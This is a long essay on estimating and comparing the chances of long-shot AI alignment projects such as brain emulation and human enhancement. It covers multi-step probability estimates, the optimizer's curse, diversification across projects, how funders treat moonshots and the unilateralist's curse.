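
Nobody can look up how often projects like brain emulation succeed, because nobody has finished one. A person who gives such a project a 2% chance has often listed the steps it must get through, guessed the chance of each and multiplied the guesses together. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, while raising each chance to 80% gives 21%.

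The table shows how someone might arrive at 2% for whole brain emulation. The figures are invented, and each one is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to AI development gives scientists enough time | 20% | 20% |
| Technicians preserve and scan a human brain in enough detail | 80% | 16% |
| Software traces the wiring accurately | 90% | 14% |
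| Scientists work out how each cell behaves | 40% | 5.8% |
| The copy keeps the original's character and stays sane | 60% | 3.5% |
| Emulated researchers solve alignment | 70% | 2.4% |
| AI developers use the solution | 80% | 1.9% |

Adding ten percentage points to the estimate for every step would raise the result to 6.8%, and subtracting ten would lower it to about 0.4%. Few people could defend any of these estimates to within ten points, so the 2% figure stands for a range whose top is nearly twenty times its bottom. A difference that large is easily enough to reverse a choice between projects. In the earlier comparison of easy and hard worlds, making the long shot five times as valuable lowered the break-even credence from 98% to 91%.

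### Steps that nobody listed

The table leaves out raising the money, finding a suitable person to copy and keeping the file away from thieves. If each has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance falls by about half, to 1%. Planners are especially likely to miss steps outside their own field. For example, ARIA's plan for provable safety also depended on specialised AI staying worth building, and it did not.

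### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has warned against the opposite mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that by late March, Trump had passed four of the six and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Yudkowsky points out in *The multiple stage fallacy* that Silver's figures implied 25%. Silver's low first estimate may have been reasonable, but he was wrong to assume that Trump would still have only an even chance at each of the last two stages after passing the first four.

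People make this error because they multiply the chance each step seems to have today, instead of its chance assuming the earlier steps have worked. They also overlook alternative routes. For example, Trump won so many delegates at the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. Most people are also reluctant to give a probability as high as 90%, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can make almost anything look impossible by listing enough steps.

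The steps in a research plan often share a cause, so treating them as independent can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that brains are easy to copy. If they are, each of seven steps has a 90% chance of success, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the seven gives 0.8%. The real chance is about half of 0.9⁷, or 24%, which is thirty times higher. Success at the first step would be strong evidence that brains are easy to copy, so it would raise the chance of success at the second to 82%.

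The 80% for the last step in the emulation table already allows for this kind of dependence. The first step assumes that governments have imposed a halt, and governments willing to do that would probably also insist on a safe but slow method that unrestrained AI companies might well ignore.

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and recommends that nobody else does. A total ban goes too far, because multiplying the chances of each step is correct as long as each chance takes the earlier steps into account. Yudkowsky's own warning against piling up convenient assumptions depends on the same formula. A person who refuses to multiply still has to estimate the overall odds somehow, and a single guess can contain the same mistakes without making them visible.

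Listing alternative routes can distort an estimate in the other direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent ways that humanity might survive and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one works is then 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the chance is under 10%. Anyone who searches for "outs", as Ladish recommends, could easily set each figure too high, because 5% already sounds pessimistic.

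### Wentworth's even odds and Yudkowsky's discount

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees with the pessimists that testing and fixing today's models won't solve the problem. He compares that approach to improving the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the Moon. Yet in *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021), he gave his own alternative a "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", and he thought AGI was most likely 10 to 15 years away.

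He planned to work out what goals and concepts are, in mathematical terms that would apply equally to a bacterium, a market or a neural network, and then build an AI that correctly learns human values. He concentrated on abstraction, the question of which concepts, such as "tree", many different minds would form from the same surroundings. He expected the field to agree on its main questions and methods within about five years, after which progress would be much faster. He based the five-year estimate on a rough look at the rate of progress and a gut feeling.

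A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth explained that the even odds already allowed for delays and bad surprises. He had privately estimated that the plan would take eight years, three for the theory and five to make it work in practice. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a median arrival time of 10 to 15 years gives a 57% to 69% chance that it takes more than eight years. For the overall odds to be even, the plan would need a 72% to 87% chance of success if it got its eight years. The required chance would be lower if AGI were less likely in the early years, but higher if the plan took longer than eight years.

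Wentworth was slightly more optimistic in 2022. He thought theory was moving faster than expected, but the practical milestone he had set for mid-2022, efficient algorithms for finding natural concepts in simulated worlds, "basically didn't happen". *The Plan* (2023) gave no new odds for the plan, but mentioned that he had once put the chance that ordinary training and fixing would be enough at roughly 10%.

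By the end of 2024, Wentworth had lowered his estimate of the chance of a good outcome to "definitely below 50%" (*The Plan*, 2024), mainly because he had largely given up hope that the field would settle on shared methods. He and his colleague David Lorell had also spent three to four months building an image editor to test the theory. They wanted users to be able to make edits such as moving one person's head by changing the right concept inside the network. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that they called the project a major mistake. They estimated that they would have to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track, which Wentworth thought was difficult but plausible.

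*The Plan* (2025) gave no new odds either and described the search for the next result as "wide open, very exploratory". One reader replied that progress looked slow for someone who had thought he was so close. Another thought the theory covered only very simple cases and that most of the work of understanding concepts remained.

Yudkowsky would have started from a far lower figure. In his April 2022 post, he wrote that if a plan in a complicated, untested field seems to have a 40% chance, "it has a 0% chance of working in real life". Even a plan that seemed certain to him might have only a 50% chance after unexpected disasters. A mistake in a rocket's design seldom makes it fly better than planned, and he expects alignment to be like rocket prototyping or computer security, but worse.

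This rule is fairly consistent when expressed in log odds. Suppose "certain to work" means 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Reducing that to 50% to account for hidden problems divides the odds by 99, a loss of about 6.6 bits. If a plan already has visible problems and a 40% chance of working, the same loss would reduce its chance to about 0.7%, which is close to the zero that Yudkowsky gave.

The size of the discount is poorly supported. Yudkowsky gives reasons for expecting hidden problems but no record of past plans with predicted and actual results, so nobody can check whether the right divisor is 99 or 3. Dividing the odds by 3 would turn the same 40% into 18%. Wentworth had also allowed for surprises before he announced his figure, so applying Yudkowsky's discount to it would partly count the same problems twice. Wentworth's later revisions do support a large discount, though they come from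 only one plan, which is unfinished. The most important bad news came from outside his own research, and he had expected the reverse.

### Why the best-looking bet is probably overrated

A person who compares many options and takes the one with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate happens to be too high, even if every estimate is honest and correct on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse.

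Suppose ten long shots each have a 1% chance of success, and a funder's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 5.4%. The funder will think that project is five times better than the rest, when all ten have the same chance of success. In one simulated ranking of charities, the top charity seemed to save around 400 lives per million dollars but actually saved about 30.

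The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, moving the least reliable estimates furthest. If the true odds of long shots typically differ by a factor of two and the estimates are off by a factor of three, only about 28% of an estimate's apparent advantage over the average, measured on a logarithmic scale, is likely to be real. The 5.4% estimate should then come down to about 1.6%.

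The curse is worst when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose ordinary projects have an average value of 5, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Long shots have an average value of only 4, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. A long shot is then almost three times as likely to get an estimate above 7, and about 17 times as likely to get one above 8. Someone who picks the highest estimate from a long list will usually end up with a long shot, even though long shots are worth less on average.

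The arithmetic is the same as in the threshold model, where it helped for a project's possible results to vary widely. Here the spread is in people's opinions of the project, and disagreement doesn't help a project reach a threshold. A pessimist who finds a project attractive because its value is so uncertain needs to know whether the uncertainty is about what it might achieve or comes from differences of opinion.

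The curse also affects pessimistic estimates. People who compare several threats to humanity and then work on the one with the highest estimated risk have probably overestimated that risk. This lowers the credence that alignment is hard, on which the break-even point depends, but it is no reason to dismiss the risk.

### Twenty tries without a success

Experience can have the opposite effect. If each attempt at something has a 1% chance of success, 82% of people who have watched twenty attempts will have seen none succeed (0.99²⁰ = 0.82). Most of them will conclude that such attempts never work. The other 18% will have seen at least one success and may think the rate is 5% or more. The average of all their estimates would be right, but a large majority would be too pessimistic.

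Twenty failures in a row are weak evidence, because there would be about a 5% chance of seeing them even if the true success rate were 14%. Someone who starts five companies, each with a 5% chance of making a fortune, has a 77% chance of failing every time and may decide they are unlucky and give up. Someone who only tries things that work 95% of the time will feel lucky, even if those successes are worth little.

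People also seem to notice the harm that chance can do more readily than the good. In three studies with 655 participants, Johnson (2013) found that people preferred an exam with 100 questions to one with 10. They understood that a short exam makes an unusually low score more likely, but not that it also makes an unusually high one more likely. This was especially true when the result depended largely on things they controlled.

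That mistake sharply lowers the chance of passing for a student who expects to fail. Someone who can answer 60% of the possible questions and needs 80% to pass has a 17% chance on the short exam and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance on the long one. A research funder who made the same mistake would reject risky projects in the one situation where they are the better choice under the threshold model. But exams differ greatly from research grants, and Johnson's results don't show how large the effect is among experienced funders.

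The two biases may not cancel out, because they tend to affect different people. The optimizer's curse mostly affects people who have picked a favourite from many ideas, even if the ideas were their own. People who judge from the few projects they have watched are more likely to underrate rare successes. An enthusiast can therefore overrate a long shot while the committee reviewing the application underrates it, and it is impossible to tell from their disagreement alone which of them is further from the truth.

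### Track records, surveys and a betting market

One outside check is the record of similar projects, such as MIRI's 2017 research push, Conjecture's cognitive emulation, ARIA's specialised AI, attempts to emulate the roundworm and Wentworth's plan. None of the five is known to have reached its original goal, but several are unfinished. Even if all five had failed, a success rate of 45% would produce that result one time in twenty. Such a short record can refute the claim that these projects usually work, but it is too short to distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.02% one.

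The comparison also depends on which projects count as similar. Scientists did finish mapping a fruit fly's brain, and engineers did prove that seL4 was correct. Both teams knew what a finished result would look like and could tell whether they were getting closer. Someone who groups brain mapping with these projects can reasonably give it good odds, but the harder step of turning a map into a working person belongs with the five.

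Expert surveys mostly cover when AGI will arrive or how likely extinction is, so they are little help in estimating whether a particular project will work. Experts can also disagree widely, even when they work at the same institute and have presumably heard the same arguments. The five MIRI researchers who answered a colleague's survey put the chance of failure between 66% and 98%, so the most hopeful thought success was 17 times as likely as the least hopeful did.

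Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a market in which bettors choose among possible reasons AGI might turn out okay. The price of an answer therefore estimates its share of the okay outcomes, not the chance that a project will succeed. If human enhancement traded at 10% and the chance of an okay outcome were 5%, the chance that AGI turned out okay because of enhancement would be about 0.5%.

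A market on whether humanity will survive would be a poor source for that second figure. Nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so even someone who thinks it 90% likely gains nothing by betting on it, and the price of survival will be too high. The question about reasons partly avoids this problem, because those bets matter only if people are alive to settle them.

The market has other problems, which affect unlikely answers most. Suppose an answer trades at 2% but deserves 0.1%. To correct the price, a bettor would have to put up 98 units to win 2, and might wait twenty years to collect, a return of about 0.1% a year. Few people would make that bet. If fifty answers were each one percentage point too high, the errors would total 50 of the market's 100 percentage points. Somebody also has to decide which reason was the right one. If a halt gave enhanced people time to solve alignment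 with formal proofs, at least three answers could count as correct.

### Whether a tiny chance should count

After all these corrections, a project may still have a very small chance of saving everyone. Fanaticism is philosophers' name for the view that any chance, however tiny, is worth more than a sure benefit if the prize is large enough.

One argument for it uses a series of small steps. Most people would give up a certain benefit for a 99% chance of one ten times as large. They would presumably also let that chance fall by a hundredth of its value for another tenfold increase, and so on. After a thousand such trades, the chance is about 1 in 23,000 and the prize is unimaginably large. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the certain benefit. Anyone who rejects it has to name a point at which a slight loss of probability outweighs a tenfold gain, and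 any such point looks arbitrary.

The best-known argument against judging bets by expected value is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. If you give the claim even a one in a billion chance of being true, handing over the wallet would save a thousand lives on average. If you still refuse, the stranger can promise to save more, so a person who always follows the arithmetic will hand over the wallet once the promise is large enough. At such low probabilities, there is also no good reason to think the promise is more likely to be true than its opposite, that handing over the wallet will cause a trillion deaths.

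A pessimist choosing between two projects that both aim at human survival can avoid much of this dispute. The benefit is the same, so a 0.2% chance of achieving it is twice as good as a 0.1% chance. Fanaticism becomes relevant when someone compares a long shot with a different kind of benefit, such as the lives a charity reliably saves now.

The chances people quote for long shots are seldom as tiny as those in Pascal's mugging. If a hundred people share the credit for a project with a 2% chance of success, each accounts for a 1 in 5,000 chance. People wear seat belts on short drives to guard against a risk of death far below one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. However, the driving risk is estimated from records of billions of journeys, while the 1 in 5,000 comes from multiplying seven guesses.

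## Spreading effort over many long shots

A project with a 2% chance of success is a poor prospect for one researcher, but the field can back many such projects at once. If twenty projects each have a 2% chance and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Real projects often depend on the same conditions. Suppose none of the twenty projects can succeed unless governments halt AI development, a halt has a 20% chance, and each project has a 10% chance of succeeding if the halt happens. Each project still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 18%. Adding more projects could not raise that chance above 20%.

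| Number of projects | Chance that at least one works, if independent | If all need a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |

Twenty projects average 0.4 successes either way. But if they all need a halt, their successes tend to come together, and a second solution adds little when one is enough.

With twenty projects already under way, adding another that needs a halt raises the overall chance of success by only about 0.24 percentage points. Raising the chance of a halt from 20% to 21% adds 0.88 points, over three times as much. With only one project, the same increase would add 0.1 points. A campaign for a halt is therefore worth more when many projects are ready to use the time. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without such projects to bailing out a leaking boat and never patching the hull.

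### What the four long shots have in common

| Long shot | Time | Political agreement | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | Longer than ordinary AI development | A decision not to race to superintelligence | About $10 million to start Conjecture |
| Provable safety | Years of work on models and specifications | Wide adoption of gatekeepers | £59 million for ARIA's programme |
| Human enhancement | About 20 years for children to grow up | A halt, unless AGI is decades away | A Manhattan Project for adult methods |
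| Whole brain emulation | Probably decades | A halt, unless AGI is decades away | Billions of dollars for a map alone |

All four would benefit greatly from governments willing to restrain AI. Three mainly need the time this would provide. Provable safety needs governments or companies to require gatekeepers, and a government prepared to halt AI development would probably be willing to require them too.

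With only four projects, their shared need for a halt lowers the chance of at least one success only slightly under the first table's assumptions, from 8% to 7%. The drop is larger for someone who thinks a halt is very unlikely but the technical problems are manageable. If a halt had a 4% chance and each project then had a 50% chance of success, each would still have a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success among the four would be less than 4%.

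The projects compete for money. A halt would help all of them at once, but a funder who pays for a brain map has less to spend on enhancing adults. Both projects might be feasible but too expensive to attempt together unless governments paid for them.

The obvious way to diversify is to add projects that could work without a halt, such as the theoretical backup plan at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In the example with four projects and a 20% chance of a halt, a fifth project would add 1.3 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds if it also needed a halt, and 1.9 if it had a 2% chance of working with or without one.

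### What failed projects can contribute

This arithmetic treats a failed project as worthless. In Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Adam Shimi argues that research usually advances through ideas that are only partly right. Copernicus's model of the planets at first predicted their positions less accurately than the old one. According to a friend, the mathematician Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, but mostly in the right direction. He and the friend formulated a conjecture that later led to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

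Shimi would not bet on any existing alignment proposal. He goes through seven of them, including Wentworth's work on abstraction, and finds both a weakness and something useful in each. He also wants a variety of researchers instead of ten copies of the best one, because people learn less from any one way of looking at a problem the longer they use it. In his example, Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but better at noticing what known physics implied.

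If Shimi is right, projects that all fail could still supply the parts of a solution. This is plausible for alignment theory, where researchers can borrow one another's concepts, but less so for the four long shots, because a cheaper way to map neurons doesn't help anyone build a program that checks proofs.

One reader agreed that many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but pointed out that many bad ideas did too, and asked whether the good ones had shared any features that people could have recognised at the time. Historical examples are also biased, because they include odd ideas that solved any important problem, whereas alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. The reader thought variety should come from many people thinking carefully, and feared that people who aimed for it directly would abandon principled thinking too soon.

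Another reader pointed out that all the proposals depend on alignment being possible, so if it isn't, they will all fail. The reader wanted at least a few people to look for a proof of impossibility, like Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematicians could not have the complete and consistent foundations they were seeking. Such a proof would end the search for a solution, but it would also strengthen the case for a permanent ban on AGI.

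A MIRI staff member similarly argued in 2022 that hundreds of people should try hundreds of research directions, since nobody knows in advance which will work, and that much of the field should then move to whichever does best. MIRI thought that too few people were trying, and that nearly all of them relied on hopeful assumptions, such as that the first powerful AI systems would be safe by default. The staff member preferred research that would probably fail but would help a great deal if it succeeded in the world MIRI expected. MIRI considered people with promising new ideas to be rare, so the staff member was not calling for everyone to be funded.

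This plan spreads effort first and concentrates it later, so it depends on how much people can learn from cheap trials. Suppose a funder has $40 million, and twenty independent projects each cost $20 million and have a 2% chance of success. Fully funding two gives about a 4% chance that at least one succeeds. The funder could instead spend $1 million on a trial of each project, then spend the remaining $20 million on the most promising one.

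There is a 33% chance that at least one of the twenty would work with full funding. The trials are therefore worth their cost if they lead the funder to choose a workable project more than about 12% of the time when one exists. Choosing at random would succeed 6% of the time, so the trials don't have to be very accurate, but they do have to test the step most likely to fail. A year of experiments might show whether a theory of concepts applies to a small neural network, but mapping brains for a year would reveal almost nothing about whether a copied person would stay sane.

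### The third person in a field

In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working to speed up human enhancement. He means that early workers can take the best opportunities, while later ones mostly add to what others are already doing.

In a simple model, each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same amount of value, so the nth person adds roughly 1/n as much as the first. The 3rd person in one field then adds about a thousand times as much as the 3,000th in an equally promising one. At those sizes, enhancement could be a hundred times less promising than ordinary AI safety and a newcomer would still add about ten times as much value by choosing it.

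Benson-Tilsen thinks the imbalance arises because people choose causes separately. Each person reaches the same reasonable conclusion about which cause matters most and joins the same field. Hardly anyone checks how much effort each cause already receives, partly because nobody has compiled that information. A cause that is only slightly less promising can therefore receive almost no effort.

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment laboratory, focuses its research on neglected ideas. It takes "many shots on goal", reasoning that each idea may have only a small chance of working, but a large enough collection has a good chance of including one that does. It provides engineers and computing power so that researchers can quickly find out which ideas work. AE Studio says that under 10% of people in the field expect present techniques to be enough by the time AGI arrives.

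*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives some support for looking beyond current approaches. The about 125 alignment researchers surveyed generally thought the field was not on track and did not cover the plausible approaches well. Yet they were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their internal workings, which many people already do, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, including AI designs with provable safety.

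Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer work with quick, measurable and prestigious results. But the answers are also consistent with researchers having considered theory and found it unpromising. Those researchers could still believe that the field is missing good approaches that nobody has proposed yet. AE Studio openly favours neglected ideas, and nearly all the respondents volunteered after seeing a post on one web forum. The survey also predates the 2026 trials in which AI agents did alignment research, so opinions may have changed.

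AE Studio's bets are less varied than the slogan suggests. It looks for methods that make a model both safer and more capable, because it expects further training to preserve them. If few such methods exist, many of its bets will fail for the same reason. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a catalogue of alignment research, estimates that about 15 people work on the programme full time. It classifies the work as suited to average conditions, but the pessimists mostly worry about the worst ones.

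Neglect is a good sign only when people avoid a project for reasons unrelated to its chances of success. Benson-Tilsen says human enhancement is somewhat taboo, which could keep able people away even if it would work. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, knew their mathematical research well and turned to other work because progress was too slow, so the lack of competition there doesn't by itself suggest that a newcomer's effort would be well spent.

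### Too little money for each project

The model in which early workers add the most also fails for projects that achieve nothing below a certain size. A mouse brain map would cost about $7 billion, so $20 million would pay for roughly 0.3% of it. If five projects each need $100 million, a funder who divides $100 million equally among them may get five failures. In such fields, the person or grant that makes a project large enough may be worth far more than the third person or grant.

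Reprogenetics can make better use of small sums than the methods for adults, such as brain drugs, gene editing and implants. Benson-Tilsen points out that genetics, reproductive medicine and stem-cell biology all advance on their own, so a few people can concentrate on the missing steps. The methods for adults have less technology in common, and a small budget spread over all of them might not advance any of them far enough.

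### How funders treat long shots

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, has invited long shots while steering most applicants away from them. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. One area, "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", was included because every approach under discussion might be insufficient. Open Philanthropy named eight areas as its favourites. It set a high bar for three others, including moonshots, and encouraged applicants to choose something else if they could.

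The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, explained that moonshots had "failed to make clear progress" and that it might lack the expertise to recognise good proposals. Applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field with little feedback and a strong case that the central problems were tractable. The funder expected to consider planning grants of three or six months for developing the idea, finding partners and, in rare cases, running a small pilot.

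These rules largely excluded human enhancement and brain emulation, because the category was for technical work on problems such as AI systems that hide dangerous behaviour. Cognitive emulation was closer to more transparent AI designs, another of the 21 areas. Coefficient Giving held that area to the same high standard because it thought the area had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability".

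The funder does not appear to have published a separate list of the moonshots it supported, so it is unclear whether any met the high bar. One researcher welcomed the call but regretted that so little of it concerned alignment itself, and expected little to come of the moonshots.

A shortage of people who can judge proposals may explain some of this caution. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the technical safety team gave $40 million in 2024 and would give over $140 million in 2025. Only three people were investigating grants. A colleague added that the team made more and better grants for theory research after Mendel joined, because he knew the subject. An outside critic thought most of the funder's grantmakers still didn't understand the hard parts of alignment well enough.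 The critic had sent the funder the names of about ten people, many of whom were willing to distribute some of the money.

Mendel also describes how a grantmaker can make a project more ambitious. The researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from the research training programme MATS, lists helping to found new organisations among the team's possible projects.

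The UK's Alignment Project has spread its money more widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. The £27 million total averages about £450,000 per project. The institute judged applications partly on feasibility, which probably counts against a project with a 2% chance of success.

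Its examples are unusual, but not all are long shots. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives and what an AI system remembers or forgets could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. None of these projects obviously needs a halt, so they add variety that the four long shots lack.

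In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. But by August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Projects that do well may therefore have to look elsewhere for money to expand.

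Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, offered larger sums. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists grants of up to $1 million and a second tier of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. The call was for technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI systems, so it too was a poor fit for human enhancement or brain emulation.

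## How a failed bet can make things worse

A failed long shot can do more harm than wasting money and time, the only losses its supporters usually count. Some pessimists argue that even a reckless project can't make matters worse because the world is already doomed, but this holds only if humanity's chance of survival is exactly zero and dying a few years sooner doesn't matter.

### A bet that can also do harm

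Suppose a project has a 0.5% chance of securing humanity's survival and a 20% chance of halving whatever chance of survival there was before. Otherwise it changes nothing. If p is the earlier chance of survival, the project changes it by

0.005 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × p/2

The first part is the gain from success and the second is the loss from harm. They are equal when p is 0.005/0.105, or about 4.8%.

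| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | +0.5 |
| 1% | 1.4% | +0.4 |
| 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 10% | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 30% | 27.4% | −2.6 |
| 50% | 45.3% | −4.7 |

Two people can agree on every detail of this project and still disagree about whether anyone should start it, because they have different estimates of humanity's chance of survival. A person who puts that chance at 1% would expect the project to raise it by two fifths, but someone who puts it at 30% would expect the project to do almost seven times as much harm as the first person expects it to do good.

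Even someone who is nearly certain of failure may not be justified in making the bet. A person who puts the chance of failure at 95% should refuse, because the remaining 5% chance of survival is slightly above the break-even point. Someone who is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 1%, but allows a 10% possibility that it is 50%, should also refuse, because their average estimate is 5.9%.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the project's chances of success and harm. If the chance of harm were 2% instead of 20%, the project would be worth starting for anyone who put survival below 33%. If the chance of harm stayed at 20% but supporters had overrated the chance of success tenfold, only people who put survival below 0.5% should want it. Anyone who ignores the risk of harm is in effect setting it to zero, and will favour the project however likely they think survival is.

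### The most pessimistic person acts first

Five MIRI researchers answered their colleague's survey, and their estimates of the chance of failure imply chances of success of 34%, 30%, 30%, 4% and 2%. If any of them could start the illustrative project alone, the two most pessimistic would do so, and the other three would want to stop them. If the group's average of 20% is right, the project would lower humanity's chance of success by 1.6 percentage points, but it would still go ahead.

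Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest estimate of the step's value. Some estimates are too high and some too low, but the step happens if even one of them is above zero. The chance of this is

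1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where V is the step's true value, N is the number of people and F(x) is the chance that one person's error is below x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people the chance is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that here a crowd of people judge one project instead of one person judging many.

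One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Some long shots are more exposed than others to the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most optimistic about a risky step can take it despite everyone else's doubts. Mapping a human brain would cost billions of dollars, more than a lone enthusiast could pay, so a funder or government has a chance to refuse. But a single researcher can publish a discovery about how the cortex learns, and nobody can undo that. The same problem arises when one party can block something good. If a halt to AI development needed the consent of every major power, the government least worried about AI could prevent it.

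*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a short reply, objects that people acting against the majority have often done great good. It cites Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands. It adds that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support them, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. One commenter on the reply thought history was a poor guide because new technology can have irreversible effects. For extinction risks, that is the better argument, because no historian could have recorded a case in which humanity died out.

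### Brain-like AI as a by-product

Emulation research could teach people how to build brain-like AI long before anyone can copy a person. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that pursuing emulation might produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person. Such a system could be as hard to understand as a brain and still lack human compassion.

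One critic of emulation research thinks that solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem would be harmful. Scientists will learn about the brain piece by piece, and some of the pieces, such as the rules by which neurons learn, could be valuable to AI companies, but only the finished copy would have a person's values. If the project used machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge, it would produce something more capable but less human, and would show the companies how to do the same. In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that emulation would work, but calls it "very dangerous" and considers the danger a more important objection than the time it would take.

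The best reply is in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, which reports a discussion between the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Sandberg. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much, because copying a brain need not require understanding its algorithms.

This reply holds only if it is possible to copy a brain without understanding it, which Byrnes doubts. If he is right, emulation is harder than its supporters hope and more likely to produce dangerous knowledge along the way. So anyone who thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed because the brain is so hard to copy should also think it is likely to cause harm.

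Even if a project achieves brain emulation, someone could still build a more powerful AI later, so humanity would have to survive two transitions. Bostrom thought emulation looked better to people who were pessimistic about controlling AI. For example, if going straight to AI has a 10% chance of ending well, while emulation has a 60% chance and the later step to AI then has a 30% chance, doing emulation first gives an 18% chance. But that gain depends on the project reaching emulation before anyone builds AI. If it has a 5% chance of doing so and a 30% chance of bringing on brain-like AI that halves the original 10%, the first possibility raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.4 percentage points and the second lowers it by 1.5.

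### Enhanced people could speed up AI

People made smarter by human intelligence amplification (HIA) could work on advancing AI as well as on aligning it. Benson-Tilsen promotes HIA, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects reasons it might increase existential risk. He doesn't believe all of them, but some do worry him.

Extra intelligence helps most when a shortage of difficult ideas is holding people back. This is true of blue-sky research on new kinds of AI, which people can do on ordinary computers and which governments would struggle to detect. Regulation depends much less on difficult ideas. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but they need time and patience to persuade officials, nearly all of whom would be unenhanced.

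Alignment may also benefit less from talent than AI development does. Developers can try many ideas at once and combine the ones that work. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning that a whole class of solutions fails, so each has to understand what the others have found before starting. Benson-Tilsen suspects that somewhat cleverer people would speed up AI development, while alignment would gain mainly from a few extraordinary people who were also patient and humble.

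Speeding up AI and alignment research equally would still be harmful. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both fields, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 15, so humanity would face AGI without a solution a decade sooner. For the solution to arrive first in this example, alignment research would have to speed up more than one and a half times as much as AI research.

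Benson-Tilsen had already explained on his blog, tsvibt, why he expects greater human intelligence to be a net benefit. He argues that making everyone less intelligent would probably not make the world safer, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence probably helps. He also thinks good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, just as a surgeon needs years of knowledge to help a patient while anyone with a knife can do harm. Very capable AI researchers might also recognise the danger, and if most of the cleverest people alive refused to build AGI, the rest would feel less comfortable continuing.

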